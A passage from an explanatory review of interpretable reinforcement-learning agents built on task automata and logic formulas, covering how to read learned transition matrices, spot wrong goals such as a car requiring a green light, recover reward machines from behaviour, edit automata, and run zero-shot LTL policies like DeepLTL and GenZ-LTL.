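To provide that guarantee, the planner needs a small grid, a known effect for every move, sensors that are never wrong, and exactly one proposition per square. Araki and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm, but they used a motion-capture system to translate the scene into a grid and assumed ready-made routines for grasping.

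### How to read the transition matrix

The matrix is a set of tables, one for each current stage. In the simplest task, the agent has to visit *a*, then *b*, without touching an obstacle. The table for its first stage looks like this:

| Next stage | *a* | *b* | Obstacle | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Visited *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

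Each column is something the agent might encounter, each row is a stage that might follow, and each number is the probability that it does. The 1 in a column marks the stage that follows. Reaching *a* moves the task forward, an obstacle ends it, and visiting *b* too early has no effect. In the table for "visited *a*", the column for *b* has its 1 in the goal row. Together, the two tables show that the agent must visit *a* and then *b*.

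The same method works for a longer task in which a robot packs a lunchbox. In the first stage, the columns for the sandwich and the burger both lead to the second stage, so a reader can see that the robot can pack either one. Dropping the item into the lunchbox leads to the third stage, picking up the banana leads to the fourth, and dropping the banana into the lunchbox leads to the goal.

Araki and colleagues plot the learned tables in shades from white to black that show how certain the model is of each transition. A blank column means that the demonstrations gave the model little evidence. This is useful to a reader because an ordinary policy network outputs an action even in situations where it has no relevant experience.

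The numbers can also predict how often something will happen. In one driving scenario, the matrix gave the car a 10% chance of treating a red light as if nothing were there. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the car drove through 9.88% of red lights.

### The green light and the keys

The driving task takes place on a 14 by 14 grid of roads. The car has to reach its destination without touching obstacles, prefer the right lane to the left, and wait at a red light until it turns green. After learning from 500 demonstrations, the agent obeyed the rules in all 1,800 test runs. A standard recurrent network trained on 6,000 demonstrations obeyed them in 58.6% of runs.

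Its matrix contained different rules.

| What the car encounters | Intended effect | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane | Moves the car to a stage with a lower reward | Probably moves the car to a stage with a lower reward |
| Red light | Moves the car to a waiting stage | Moves the car to a copy of the first stage with a lower reward |
| Green light | Ends the waiting | Makes it possible to reach the goal |
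| Destination | Completes the task | Completes the task only after a green light |

The agent had learned to treat the green light as a subgoal. Araki and colleagues explain that every route in this world passes a green light before the destination, so the demonstrations could not show that the light was unnecessary. The mistaken rule would also explain why the experts waited at red lights, because a car that needed a green light would wait for one.

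This closely resembles CoinRun, where every coin had a wall behind it, just as every route here had a green light. It is perhaps even closer to keys and chests, where the agent also came to treat an intermediate step as a goal.

The CoinRun experimenters had to move the coin to discover the wrong goal, whereas the driving agent's wrong goal was visible in the matrix while the car was still scoring 100%. A reader can also use the matrix to choose tests. If the road had no traffic lights, arriving at the destination would not complete the task as the matrix defines it, so the car would have no reason to drive there. If the only green light were on a side street, a reader would expect the car to detour to it. On a road with several lights, the "red light" column for the stage after the first green light would show whether the car still has a reason to stop.

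Araki and colleagues report no such tests, so they read the wrong goal, the green light, in the agent's rules but did not observe it in the agent's behaviour. It also falls outside the strict definition of goal misgeneralization, because the agent learned from demonstrations instead of a reward, and nobody showed it competently pursuing green lights in a new setting. But the planner calculates every move from the matrix, so the prediction is much more reliable than a guess about a neural network. Someone who notices the mistake can add demonstrations on roads without lights or edit the matrix directly.

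The second discrepancy appeared in a dungeon with four keys, four locked doors and a goal. The intended rules were general: reach the goal, avoid obstacles, and never go to a door before picking up its key. But the layout forced every expert to open door A first, then D, B and C. The agent learned a fixed nine-step sequence, starting with key A and door A and ending at the goal. It succeeded in all 1,800 test runs, while the recurrent network succeeded in none.

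The table for the first stage has clear entries only for key A, obstacles and empty squares. The columns for the other keys and all the doors are blank, so a reader can see that the agent has learned nothing about what happens if it picks up key D first. In a dungeon with a single door between the agent and the goal, the general rules would let the agent fetch one key and go through, but the recipe, taken literally, would still require all four keys and all four doors.

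Araki and colleagues describe the recipe as a valid set of rules that is easy to interpret, which is true for this dungeon. Whether it is a wrong goal depends on where the designer meant to use the agent. By reading the matrix, the designer can at least notice this issue before moving the agent somewhere else.

### Who did the reading

The researchers who had written the true rules read these matrices themselves. They compared each learned matrix with the correct one, which made differences easy to spot. Even so, they write that the driving and dungeon matrices needed closer inspection than the others.

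It is fair to assume some of that knowledge. A designer who inspects an agent normally knows the intended task, and must know it to recognize the green light as a mistake. Someone who didn't know the task might take "pass a green light, then go to the destination" for a sensible traffic rule. But a designer would not usually have a correct matrix to compare with, since the point of learning from demonstrations is to avoid writing one.

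Size is another obstacle. The dungeon recipe needs nine working stages, plus the goal and the trap. With ten propositions and a column for empty squares, each table has 11 columns and 11 rows. The nine tables together have 1,089 entries. Most entries are blank or zero, and the pattern is regular, so a patient reader could work through them. But Siu and colleagues' participants were often confidently wrong about formulas with far fewer symbols.

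In a better test, experimenters would give outsiders the learned driving matrix and a description of the intended rules, then ask them what the car will do on a road with no traffic lights. The experimenters could compare the answers with the car's behaviour. They could also include some correct matrices to find out how often people see faults that aren't there.

### A wrong goal in a decision tree

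One case study did compare a reading with later behaviour, although the agent had no automaton. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) introduces SYMPOL, a method for training an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The agent chooses each action by following a series of yes-or-no tests on what it observes.

The agent trained in DistShift, a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. It sees the 3 by 3 block of squares near it, and each question in the tree is whether a given object is on a given square of that block. The agent reliably solved the task, but Marton saw from the tree that it had learned little more than to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had no rule for getting around lava.

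From these rules, we would expect the agent to fail if the goal or the lava moved. Marton built test worlds with both in random places, and the agent got stuck as expected. This diagnosis suggested training in randomised worlds. After that training, SYMPOL produced a new tree that led the agent to recognise the goal and walk into it, and the agent solved the randomised worlds.

The wrong goal is less clear than in the driving task. A transition matrix lists what the agent has to reach, but a tree lists only the agent's reactions, so the reader has to infer the goal from them. Marton presents the result as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck may have lost competence instead. Marton was also both the paper's author and the tree's reader, and DistShift was designed to expose this kind of failure. Neural networks behaved the same way in the test worlds, so the tree made the fault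 easier to see but did not prevent it.

In both SYMPOL and the planner of Araki and colleagues, the structure people read is the one that chooses the actions. Researchers more often train a neural network first and then fit a tree to imitate it. Marton measured how far the final tree's score fell below the score in training. The gap was about 3.4 and 2.5 standard deviations for imitation trees of two sizes, and close to zero for SYMPOL. An imitation tree may therefore describe a different agent from the one that was trained.

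Making the policy readable can limit what the agent is able to do. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes across five control tasks and matched neural networks on some of them. But in a simulated moon landing, the tree scored −57 on average, compared with 241 for the network.

### Recovering a machine from a finished agent

These agents were designed to be readable, but for an agent trained another way, the only evidence of its goals may be its behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents a method that recovers a reward machine from an agent's policy without access to the rewards or the machine state. Other researchers extract state machines from the internal activity of recurrent networks, but this method needs only the agent's choices.

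The observer knows the environment and its labelling function. For each square *s* and each sequence of labels σ that could lead there, the observer also knows the probability π(*a* | *s*, σ) that the agent takes action *a*. The method uses one inference:

If π(*a* | *s*, σ) ≠ π(*a* | *s*, σ′) for some *s* and *a*, then σ and σ′ lead to different machine states.

In the four-move delivery, the agent makes a different move on each visit to its starting square, so the history with coffee and the history without it must belong to different stages. An agent may also make the same move at two different stages, so matching moves do not show that two histories belong to the same stage.

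The software collects all the pairs of histories after which the agent acts differently somewhere, and passes them as constraints to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that meet a set of conditions. Each variable stands for one possible arrow in the machine. The search starts with one machine state and adds more until it finds a machine in which the two histories in every pair lead to different states. Finally, the software computes rewards that would make the agent's behaviour optimal.

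Shehab and colleagues tried this on an agent that patrols four rooms in order on a 4 by 4 grid. The true machine has four states. Histories of up to six labels gave 7,264 pairs, and the solver found six machines that fit. All six were the true machine and differed only in the numbering of the three states after the first, which can be numbered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. A theorem guarantees success if the histories are as long as the number of grid cells times the square of the largest number of machine states allowed. For this task that would be 16 × 4² = 256 labels, but six were enough.

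### Which machines behaviour can tell apart

Some reward machines can't be told apart even with complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour. Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in an environment if the best policies for them act identically after every history that can occur there. Their method can recover the true machine only up to this equivalence.

Some of the ambiguity concerns rewards. For example, a delivery machine with reward shaping and one without it would be indistinguishable from the agent's behaviour. Other ambiguities concern events that never happen. If no office contains a coffee machine, the agent's behaviour gives no evidence about how its reward machine would treat an office that did.

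The most troublesome ambiguity for a person checking an agent is whether it has succeeded or failed. In one example, a robot must stack blocks in arrangement *a* and then arrangement *b* without passing through a forbidden arrangement *d*. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through *d*, it can still get a single reward of 0.2, and then nothing. In either case, its later moves no longer affect its reward, so the best policy is to move at random, and a robot that has succeeded behaves exactly like one that has failed.

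When Shehab and colleagues allowed up to four machine states, the number in the true machine, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour. When they allowed at most three, only one did, ignoring differences in how the states are numbered. This smaller machine does not need separate states for success and failure, because the robot behaves the same way after either. The robot avoids *d* beforehand, and the computed rewards can reflect this, but a reader who looked only at the states could miss the prohibition. Preferring the smallest machine, as ISA also does, makes a diagram easier to read but can remove a distinction that matters.

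Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the labels. The software receives only the sequence of squares the agent visited and its choices after each sequence, and infers the labelling function and the machine together. In a 4 by 4 warehouse, an agent alternated between a pick-up and a drop-off square while avoiding four dangerous ones. The software recovered the true machine and sorted the squares into four groups: pick-up, drop-off, danger and everything else. It found 12 solutions, which differed only in how they numbered the groups and states.

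Like the symbols that other methods learn from reward, the recovered groups have no names, so a person has to look at the map to see that one group is the pick-up point. Even then, the map may not show what the agent's goal is. If the only coffee machine is in the north-west corner, the software would identify that square as the one that changes the agent's stage, but this would not show whether the agent was looking for coffee or for the corner.

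The amount of data grows quickly because the number of possible histories rises exponentially with their length. For the patrol task, set in a world of only 16 squares, histories of up to nine squares produced about 414 million pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues reduce this by asking about selected histories. The software keeps a sample of the machines that still fit the data and looks for a pair of histories that about half of them assign to the same state and half to different states. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, that pair rules out about half of the sample. This method needed only about 292,000 pairs and half the computing time, and in the best setting 96.6% of trials reached the correct machine.

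The agents in these experiments were exact optimal solutions for small worlds with known rules. A trained neural network is at best approximately optimal, and its action probabilities will vary slightly for reasons unrelated to the task. If the network chose "left" 98.1% of the time after one history and 98.3% after another, applying the inference literally would assign the two histories to different stages, adding states to the recovered machine that correspond to noise. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from recorded runs with statistical methods that tolerate error, as researchers already do when the labels are known. The observer would still have to decide how large a difference in behaviour counts as a change of goal.

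## Changing an agent's behaviour by editing its automaton

A designer who finds the unnecessary green light in the driving agent's matrix can remove it in seconds, but the agent behaves differently only if the part that chooses its actions uses the edited matrix. A planner uses it the next time it plans, but a network trained with the old automaton still contains the old values.

### Why a trained agent may not follow an edit

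Suppose an agent has learned the delivery task by Q-learning for reward machines, and somebody then replaces "coffee" with "mail" in the reward machine. The software that tracks the reward machine's state immediately uses the edited version, so reaching the coffee machine no longer moves the agent to the second stage. But the agent's estimates for the first stage still favour moving towards the coffee machine, because reaching it in training led to that valuable second stage. The agent would probably walk to the coffee machine's square and keep stepping on and off it.

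The agent's estimates for the second stage are still correct, because the route to the office is the same with mail as with coffee. In general, an edit outdates the estimates for the stage it changes and for every earlier stage that leads there. Changing the delivery point would therefore disrupt more than changing the item, because it would affect the first stage as well as the second. The best coffee machine for the old office may be the wrong one for the new destination.

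Araki and colleagues make the same point in *The Logical Options Framework*, arguing that the subpolicies of a reward machine learn one particular path through the automaton, so they are not guaranteed to carry out a changed automaton without retraining. If the software kept a log of the agent's moves and the propositions that were true, it could retrain the agent on that log after recomputing every reward and machine state under the new machine. The log would have to include visits to the mail room. Other researchers try to avoid retraining altogether with a single policy that accepts any automaton as input.

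### Tracing an edit through the planner

Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata*, put the automaton inside the planning algorithm, so changing a transition changes the plan. Logical value iteration uses the automaton's transition matrix only in the last of its three calculations, which carries value from one stage to another. After an edit, the planner uses the new matrix to recalculate the value of every square at every stage.

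In a simple example, four squares lie in a row: a coffee machine, the agent's starting square, the office and the mail room. Finishing the task is worth 1, and each move multiplies the value of what follows by 0.9. In the original automaton, the agent has to fetch coffee. The edit changes two columns in the table for the first stage. The 1 in the coffee column moves from "has item" to "needs item", and the 1 in the mail column moves the other way.

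| Value of being on the square | Coffee machine | Start | Office | Mail room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has item (before and after the edit) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Needs item, before the edit | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| Needs item, after the edit | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Before the edit, reaching the coffee machine's square moves the agent to "has item", so the square is worth 0.81 at both stages. In the first stage, each step away from it multiplies the value by 0.9, so the start is worth 0.729 and the office 0.656. An agent at the start therefore moves left, towards the coffee machine. After the edit, the mail room moves the agent to "has item" instead. The mail room is worth 0.9 and the office, which is on the way to it, is worth 0.81, so the agent moves right. Once it has the mail, it returns to the office using the "has item" values, which the edit did not change.

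The planner needs no examples of anyone fetching mail, as long as its map shows the mail room.

### Edited rules on a robot arm

Araki and colleagues tried such edits on a Jaco robot arm, which has a three-fingered hand and was mounted on a mobile base. The model learned its rules from simulated demonstrations. The researchers then changed entries in the matrix by hand, had the planner compute a path for the arm, and ran each version of the rules 20 times.

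| Task | Rules | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lunchbox | As learned: sandwich or burger, then banana | 20 |
| Lunchbox | Edited: sandwich, then banana | 20 |
| Lunchbox | Edited: burger, then banana | 19 |
| Lunchbox | Edited: banana, then sandwich or burger | 19 |
| Cabinet | As learned: check the lock, and fetch the key if it is locked | 20 |
| Cabinet | Edited: fetch the key, then check the lock | 17 |

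To make the robot pack only the sandwich, they changed one column in the first stage, so that picking up the burger led back to that stage instead of on to the second. To make it pack the banana first, they changed three columns in each of two stages. In the first stage, picking up the banana now led onwards and picking up either of the other two items led back. In the third stage, where the robot picks up its second item, the banana led back and the other two led onwards. The stages for dropping an item into the lunchbox stayed the same because they apply to whatever the robot is holding.

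The cabinet edit was for a robot that already knows the cabinet is locked. It changed three stages:

- In the first stage, checking the lock led to the trap state, and picking up the key led onwards.
- In the stage where the robot would previously have fetched the key, checking the lock became the event that moved the task forward.
- After the check, picking up the key led to the trap state, so that the robot would go on to unlock the cabinet.

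The trap state is a convenient way to control the order, but it changes what the automaton means. Under the edited rules, a robot that checks the lock too early has failed the task, even though it has done no harm. Someone reading the matrix later could mistake this for a real prohibition. The sandwich edit, by contrast, makes the burger useless without forbidding it, so nothing in the edit makes the planner keep the arm away from a burger in its path.

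The robot succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with the edited rules and in all 40 with the learned rules. Araki and colleagues attribute all five failures to the hardware, such as the hand dropping an object or losing its grip on the key, so the planner apparently followed every edit. Ready-made routines did the grasping, so no learned subpolicy could depart from the plan.

### Repairing a fault

The same researchers also repaired the driving matrix that let the car ignore one red light in ten. They moved the 0.1 from the row for the initial stage to the row for the red-light stage, which raised the entry there from 0.9 to 1. In 1,000 simulated runs with the repaired matrix, the car never ran a red light.

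The fault represents what a model might learn from drivers who break the rules, but the researchers wrote it into the matrix themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the planner follows the matrix, but not whether learning from bad drivers would produce a fault that is so easy to identify. Real drivers might run red lights mainly when the junction is empty, and a single entry for "red light" could not distinguish that habit from running them regardless of traffic.

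The unnecessary green-light requirement would be harder to repair, because it is also what makes the car wait at red lights. If the designer only changed the automaton so that reaching the destination completed the task with or without a green light, the car might drive through red lights despite a somewhat lower reward. The designer would have to add a proper waiting stage in the same edit. The planner's response to any edit is predictable in principle, but a person predicting it has to notice what else the faulty rule was doing. Araki and colleagues did not try this repair.

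### Planning over learned subpolicies

Logical value iteration needs a small grid and known moves. The Logical Options Framework keeps the planning but lets the agent learn how to move, with neural networks if necessary. Araki and colleagues train one option for each subgoal, and a meta-policy chooses which option to run at each stage.

The method divides propositions into three kinds. Subgoals are things the agent can achieve, such as being at the grocery store. Safety propositions are things it should avoid, such as driving into a lake. Events are outside its control, such as a phone call from a partner who offers to collect the child from school. The automaton contains the subgoals and events, while the safety propositions become penalties that the agent receives as it trains its options.

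Each option is trained without the automaton, so the coffee option is the same whether coffee comes first or last. Delivering both coffee and mail takes three options (coffee, mail and office), while the hierarchical method for reward machines has five options that move the task forward.

The meta-policy comes from value iteration over the options. In the experiments, later costs count as much as earlier ones and each option is assumed to end at its subgoal. Without events, the calculation then reduces to

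*Q*(*u*, *s*, *o*) = *R*ₒ(*s*) + *V*(*u′*, *g*ₒ)

*V*(*u*, *s*) = max *Q*(*u*, *s*, *o*) over all options *o*

where *R*ₒ(*s*) is the total reward, always negative, for travelling from *s* to the option's subgoal, *g*ₒ is the place where the option ends, and *u′* is the stage that the automaton enters there. The agent already knows the travel costs from training its options. An edit changes only which stage follows which subgoal, so the planner can compare the new routes without any further experience in the environment. For example, it can turn "go shopping or pick up the child, then go home" into "go home or pick up the child, then go shopping".

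Araki and colleagues tested this in a delivery grid, on a simulated two-joint arm, and on a simulated arm that packs objects. The tasks included a fixed sequence, a choice between two deliveries, and a delivery that might be cancelled. Once the options were trained, value iteration found the best meta-policy for a task in 10 to 50 steps, compared with tens of thousands of steps to learn the original policy. Q-learning took about 50 to 250 steps to learn the meta-policy. A simpler agent that always pursued whichever next subgoal was easiest to reach needed no retraining, but it sometimes took a worse route overall.

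Reusable options can also limit performance, as they did in the hierarchical method for the simulated cheetah. On the two-jointed arm, agents with a reward machine learned far more slowly but eventually earned more reward, because they could swing through one subgoal towards the next.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

Araki and colleagues prove that the plan will satisfy the task under certain conditions. The agent must be able to reach every place from every other, and achieving subgoals must be enough to get from any stage of the automaton to the final one. Every action must have a finite negative reward. An option's training run may end only at its subgoal, and the whole task may end only at the final stage. Finishing then brings a finite total penalty, while never finishing brings an infinite one, so the best policy always finishes.

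For the plan also to be the best possible one, each subgoal must correspond to a single state. An office with two coffee machines breaks this condition, although a designer could restore it by giving each machine its own proposition. Even then, the condition fails in continuous environments, where a subgoal is a small region instead of a point. A neural network that only approximates the best option may also miss its subgoal, and then the proof does not apply.

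Prohibitions have no such guarantee. In the delivery grid, each step carries a penalty of 1, and hitting an obstacle adds a penalty of 1,000. The task formula contains "always avoid obstacles", but an agent trained with these penalties will hit one if the only alternative is a detour of more than 1,000 extra steps, or if there is no other route. Someone who read only the formula would wrongly predict that the agent would not hit an obstacle blocking its only corridor. Araki and colleagues acknowledge that their design puts finishing the task ahead of safety, and suggest reversing that priority by ending the run when the agent violates a prohibition.

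### What an edit cannot change

Adding a subgoal to an agent's automaton works only if the agent has a trained option for reaching it. If the office agent has never learned to reach the printer, adding "printer" to its automaton leaves the meta-policy without an option to select for that subgoal.

Changing a safety rule also requires retraining, because the options learned their routes under the old rule. If a designer decides the agent should keep off the carpet, any option trained before that decision may still cross it. Rules that apply only at some stages, such as avoiding the stairs while carrying coffee, need options trained both with and without the rule. This is an awkward limitation, since a safety rule is often what a designer most urgently wants to change.

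Editing the automaton also can't correct a subpolicy that has learned the wrong goal. Suppose the coffee machine stands in the north-west corner, and the coffee subpolicy has learned to go to that corner rather than to the machine. Replacing "coffee" with "mail" sends the agent to the mail room, and changing it back sends the agent to the corner again. Every edit has the predicted effect as long as the machine stays where it is. Successful edits therefore show that the automaton controls which subpolicy runs, but not what each subpolicy has learned to pursue. The experimenter still has to move the coffee machine to find out whether the agent follows it or returns to the corner.

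### Rules that choose every action

Edits can change more of an agent's behaviour if rules choose each action directly. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) train a network whose units approximate logical "and" and "or". After training, software removes unnecessary connections and rounds each remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6. It can then translate the network into rules that specify an action for each combination of facts, and translate edited rules back into an equivalent network.

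Baugh and colleagues tested this in a corridor with three doors, where the agent opens each door with a "toggle" action and finally walks onto the goal. They then changed how the task ends. In one variant, the agent has to toggle the goal from the square in front of it, and in another it has to stand on the goal and toggle. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor could not finish either variant. They edited the rules by hand, and an agent using either the edited rules or the networks built from them finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining.

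The facts in these rules have labels such as "a_3" and "a_12", because a separate neural encoder creates them from what the agent sees. Anyone editing the rules has to look up what each label stands for, and the translation back into a network does not cover the encoder. Rounding the network can also change the agent before anyone edits it. Of 32 training runs, 25 produced usable rules. In six of the others, the agent never learned to finish the corridor, and in the seventh, the rounded network selected two actions at once.

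In *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes the edits. Between runs, the model reads records of what went wrong and suggests a change to a knowledge base of facts, rules and procedures. A program checks that the change is well formed, then reruns the failed cases along with a protected set of other cases. It accepts the edit only if the failed cases improve and the protected ones do not get worse. An improvement can be a higher success rate or, at the same success rate, something like fewer invalid actions. During the task, a program uses the knowledge base to choose every action, without consulting a language model.

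One repair is for an agent that carries the right object to a closed cabinet and repeatedly tries to put it inside. The edit adds a rule to open the container when the agent is holding the object at its destination and the container is closed. The existing rule for putting the object down then works.

Cao and colleagues started with no task rules and tested the agent on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Three rounds of edits added 13 rules:

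| Round | Ability added | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picking up and placing objects | 0 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| 2 | Using a light | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 3 | Cleaning, heating and cooling objects | 0 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

No round of edits reduced success on tasks the agent could already solve. But these edits gave the agent abilities it lacked, and none replaced one goal with another. Side effects are easier to avoid when the new rules cover situations where the agent was already failing.

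The same study compared different ways of using the rules. A language model solved 39.5% of the household tasks without access to the knowledge base, 50% with the whole knowledge base in its prompt, and 97.8% when it could query the knowledge base through tools. The program that executes the rules directly solved all of them. Correct, readable rules may therefore have a limited effect on an agent that is free to interpret them.

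### Edits by people who did not build the system

Researchers who knew their own systems well made or designed all the edits to automata described above. Outsiders have edited another kind of readable policy. LEAPS writes short programs, with loops and conditions, to control a simulated robot on a grid. Its developers asked people with programming experience, who knew neither the programming language nor the tasks, to improve three programs that worked poorly. Each person had 30 minutes per program. They first changed up to five statements, then tried again with at most three changes.

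| Task | Original reward | With 3 edits | With 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add markers to squares that already have one | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Put a marker in each corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Pick up a marker from every square | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The developers report average improvements of 97.1% and 125%. The corner task contributes most to these figures because its original score was so low. Averaged over the three tasks, the reward rose from about 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five. These results come from only three people, who had already practised with five edits when they attempted three, so the three-edit and five-edit results are not directly comparable.

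The participants could also watch the robot run each edited program and see its new reward before revising the program again. The study therefore shows that people can improve such programs by reading and experimenting, but not that they can predict what an edit will do. In the corner task, the original program was mostly right turns. One successful edit added a loop that makes the robot walk along each side and place a marker at the end, which is close to writing a new solution.

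No published study seems to have given outsiders a task automaton to edit. They might find a five-stage automaton easier to change than a page of code. But a LEAPS program determines every move, whereas an automaton leaves the moves between stages to a planner or a subpolicy, so people editing it would have to predict those moves too. In a fair test, participants would write down what they expect the agent to do before they see it run, and some edits would need a subgoal for which the agent has no option.

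## Policies that take a new task automaton as input

If a policy takes a description of the automaton as input, editing the automaton would not require retraining the policy. Researchers train one such policy on many tasks, giving it a description of the current task along with its observations. After training, a person steers the agent by supplying a new specification. Researchers call this "zero-shot" execution if the specification was not part of the training.

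Policies trained with reward machines receive only the identity of the current state from the automaton. The same state label can mean different things in different machines, so *u*₁ might mean "has coffee" in one and something unrelated in another. A policy for arbitrary automata therefore needs an input that describes what the agent still has to do. The methods differ mainly in how they produce that description.

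### A formula that shrinks

LTL2Action, which Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the policy the formula itself. After each step, software rewrites the formula to contain only what remains to be done, a procedure called formula progression. For example, when the agent reaches the coffee machine, F(coffee ∧ F office) becomes F office. A neural network encodes the structure of the remaining formula, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true".

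This reward rules out tasks that never end, as Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. An instruction to keep visiting the mail room forever never simplifies to "true", so the agent would never receive a reward. Giuri and colleagues add that the network has to learn from rewards what "until" and "eventually" mean. Later methods use an automaton to represent those meanings.

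### DeepLTL, step by step

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which handles runs that never end. A run satisfies the task if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. If the task has an end, the accepting state loops back to itself, so the agent only has to reach it once.

Suppose that the office agent has to fetch both coffee and mail, in either order, and must not step on a plant until it has both. With U for "until", the formula is:

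(¬plant U coffee) ∧ (¬plant U mail)

The automaton starts in "needs both". Getting coffee moves it to "has coffee", getting mail moves it to "has mail", and getting the missing item then moves it to "done", the accepting state. Stepping on a plant before that moves it to "failed". Software searches for every path from the current state to an accepting loop and finds two. For each path, it lists the events to reach, which move the automaton along the path, and the events to avoid, which move it off the path.

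| Path | Reach first | Avoid meanwhile | Reach next | Avoid meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee first | Coffee | Mail, plant | Mail | Plant |
| Mail first | Mail | Coffee, plant | Coffee | Plant |

In the first row, the agent must avoid the mail room on its way to the coffee machine, although picking up the mail early would do no harm. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every other transition restricts the policy too much. They therefore keep an event on the avoid list only if it would lower the estimated value of the agent's situation by a set amount (0.4 in their experiments). In this example, the mail would come off the list and the plant would stay on it.

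The policy trains on randomly generated lists like these and never on formulas. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a list and −1 for triggering an event it should avoid, which also ends the run. Training starts with single events and moves on to longer lists as the agent improves. The network encodes a list from its last step back to its first, so that the next thing to reach has the most influence on the action.

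When someone supplies a new formula, a second network estimates the value of each path from the agent's current position. Suppose the coffee-first path takes 7 moves and the mail-first path takes 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that never fails would earn 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 on the first path and 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 on the second, so the software selects coffee first. The policy follows that path until the automaton changes state, and then the software searches and chooses again.

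Now suppose that the shorter route passes close to some plants, and that on a fraction *p* of attempts the agent steps on one at its third move. The value of that route falls to

0.53 · (1 − *p*) − 0.81 · *p*

This is still more than 0.43 when *p* is below about 7.5%. The software would take a 7% risk of breaking a plant to save two moves, although the formula forbids breaking plants and sets no requirement on speed. Jackermeier and Abate chose this trade-off because they consider efficiency important in practice. They also describe a version of the method that puts satisfying the formula first, but leave testing it to future work.

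An observer may be unable to tell which item an agent with a reward-machine policy is going for. With DeepLTL, the selected path is a readable list, so the observer can see that the agent's current instruction is to get coffee first.

### Success on unseen formulas

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in three simulated worlds. LetterWorld is a 7 by 7 grid with twelve letters, each in two random squares. In ZoneEnv, a robot with distance sensors steers between randomly placed zones of four colours. FlatWorld is a flat area with overlapping coloured regions. On eleven complex formulas in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, DeepLTL succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs and LTL2Action in 14% to 93%.

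The agent also performed well on tasks much longer than those in training. In LetterWorld, it trained on lists of at most three steps, but it succeeded in 98% of runs when it had to reach twelve letters in order, and in 95% when it had to reach six while avoiding another letter at each step. In 98% of runs, it also satisfied a formula whose automaton had 656 states. An agent can therefore reliably follow an automaton that is too large for a person to inspect.

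Success fell to 82% on a much simpler formula, which told the agent to avoid five letters until it reached a sixth, and then to reach a seventh. The forbidden letters take up 10 of the 49 squares. Jackermeier and Abate conclude that difficulty depends mainly on the environment, not on the formula. Success also tended to fall as they added regions to FlatWorld, because some training runs produced a policy that could not reliably reach one of them. Such a policy fails every task that requires that region, so it makes sense to test each proposition separately before trusting an agent with long formulas.

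They also compared DeepLTL with RAD-embeddings, a method by Yalcinkaya and colleagues that encodes the whole automaton as a list of numbers (an embedding). The two methods succeeded about equally often on automata with four to eight states. On two automata with 15 and 19 states, RAD-embeddings succeeded in about 65% of runs and DeepLTL in more than 90%.

The "unseen" formulas in these results were new to the policy, but the lists that software extracted from them may have appeared in its training. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) note in *One Subgoal at a Time* that the lists for several of the ZoneEnv formulas were probably in DeepLTL's training.

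### One subgoal at a time

GenZ-LTL, a method from Guo and colleagues, gives the policy only the next thing to reach and the things to avoid on the way, so the policy never has to process an unfamiliar list. It receives a twelve-step task as twelve short tasks.

GenZ-LTL also treats prohibitions differently. DeepLTL counts a violation as a loss of reward, which a faster route can outweigh. Guo and colleagues train a separate network to estimate the worst violation the agent will commit from its current situation, and they require the policy to keep that estimate at or below zero wherever possible. When several subgoals are available, the software picks the one with the highest

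*V*ᵣ − λ · *V*ₕ

where *V*ᵣ is the expected reward, *V*ₕ is the expected worst violation, and the weight λ depends on the situation. If the agent has not reached the subgoal after a time limit, it switches to another. This helps with instructions such as "reach a place that is both blue and green, or reach magenta" in a world where blue and green never overlap. The other methods often got stuck on this task.

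GenZ-LTL also changes what the policy observes. The robot in ZoneEnv normally has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL replaces these with two sets, one for zones to reach and one for zones to avoid, so a blue target produces the same input as a green one. The policy cannot learn to prefer blue, as some of Brown and Young's maze agents did, because its input doesn't include colour. But the software needs a mapping from readings to colours in advance. This requires correct labels for everything in view, whereas an ordinary labelling function only has to report what is true at the current step.

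Guo and colleagues reused eight of Jackermeier and Abate's formulas and wrote eight others with longer sequences and more prohibitions. The table gives average success rates.

| Formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, reused | 62% | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, harder | 24% | 76% | 82% | 95% |
| ZoneEnv, reused | 57% | 91% | 94% | 99% |
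| ZoneEnv, harder | 12% | 87% | 70% | 98% |

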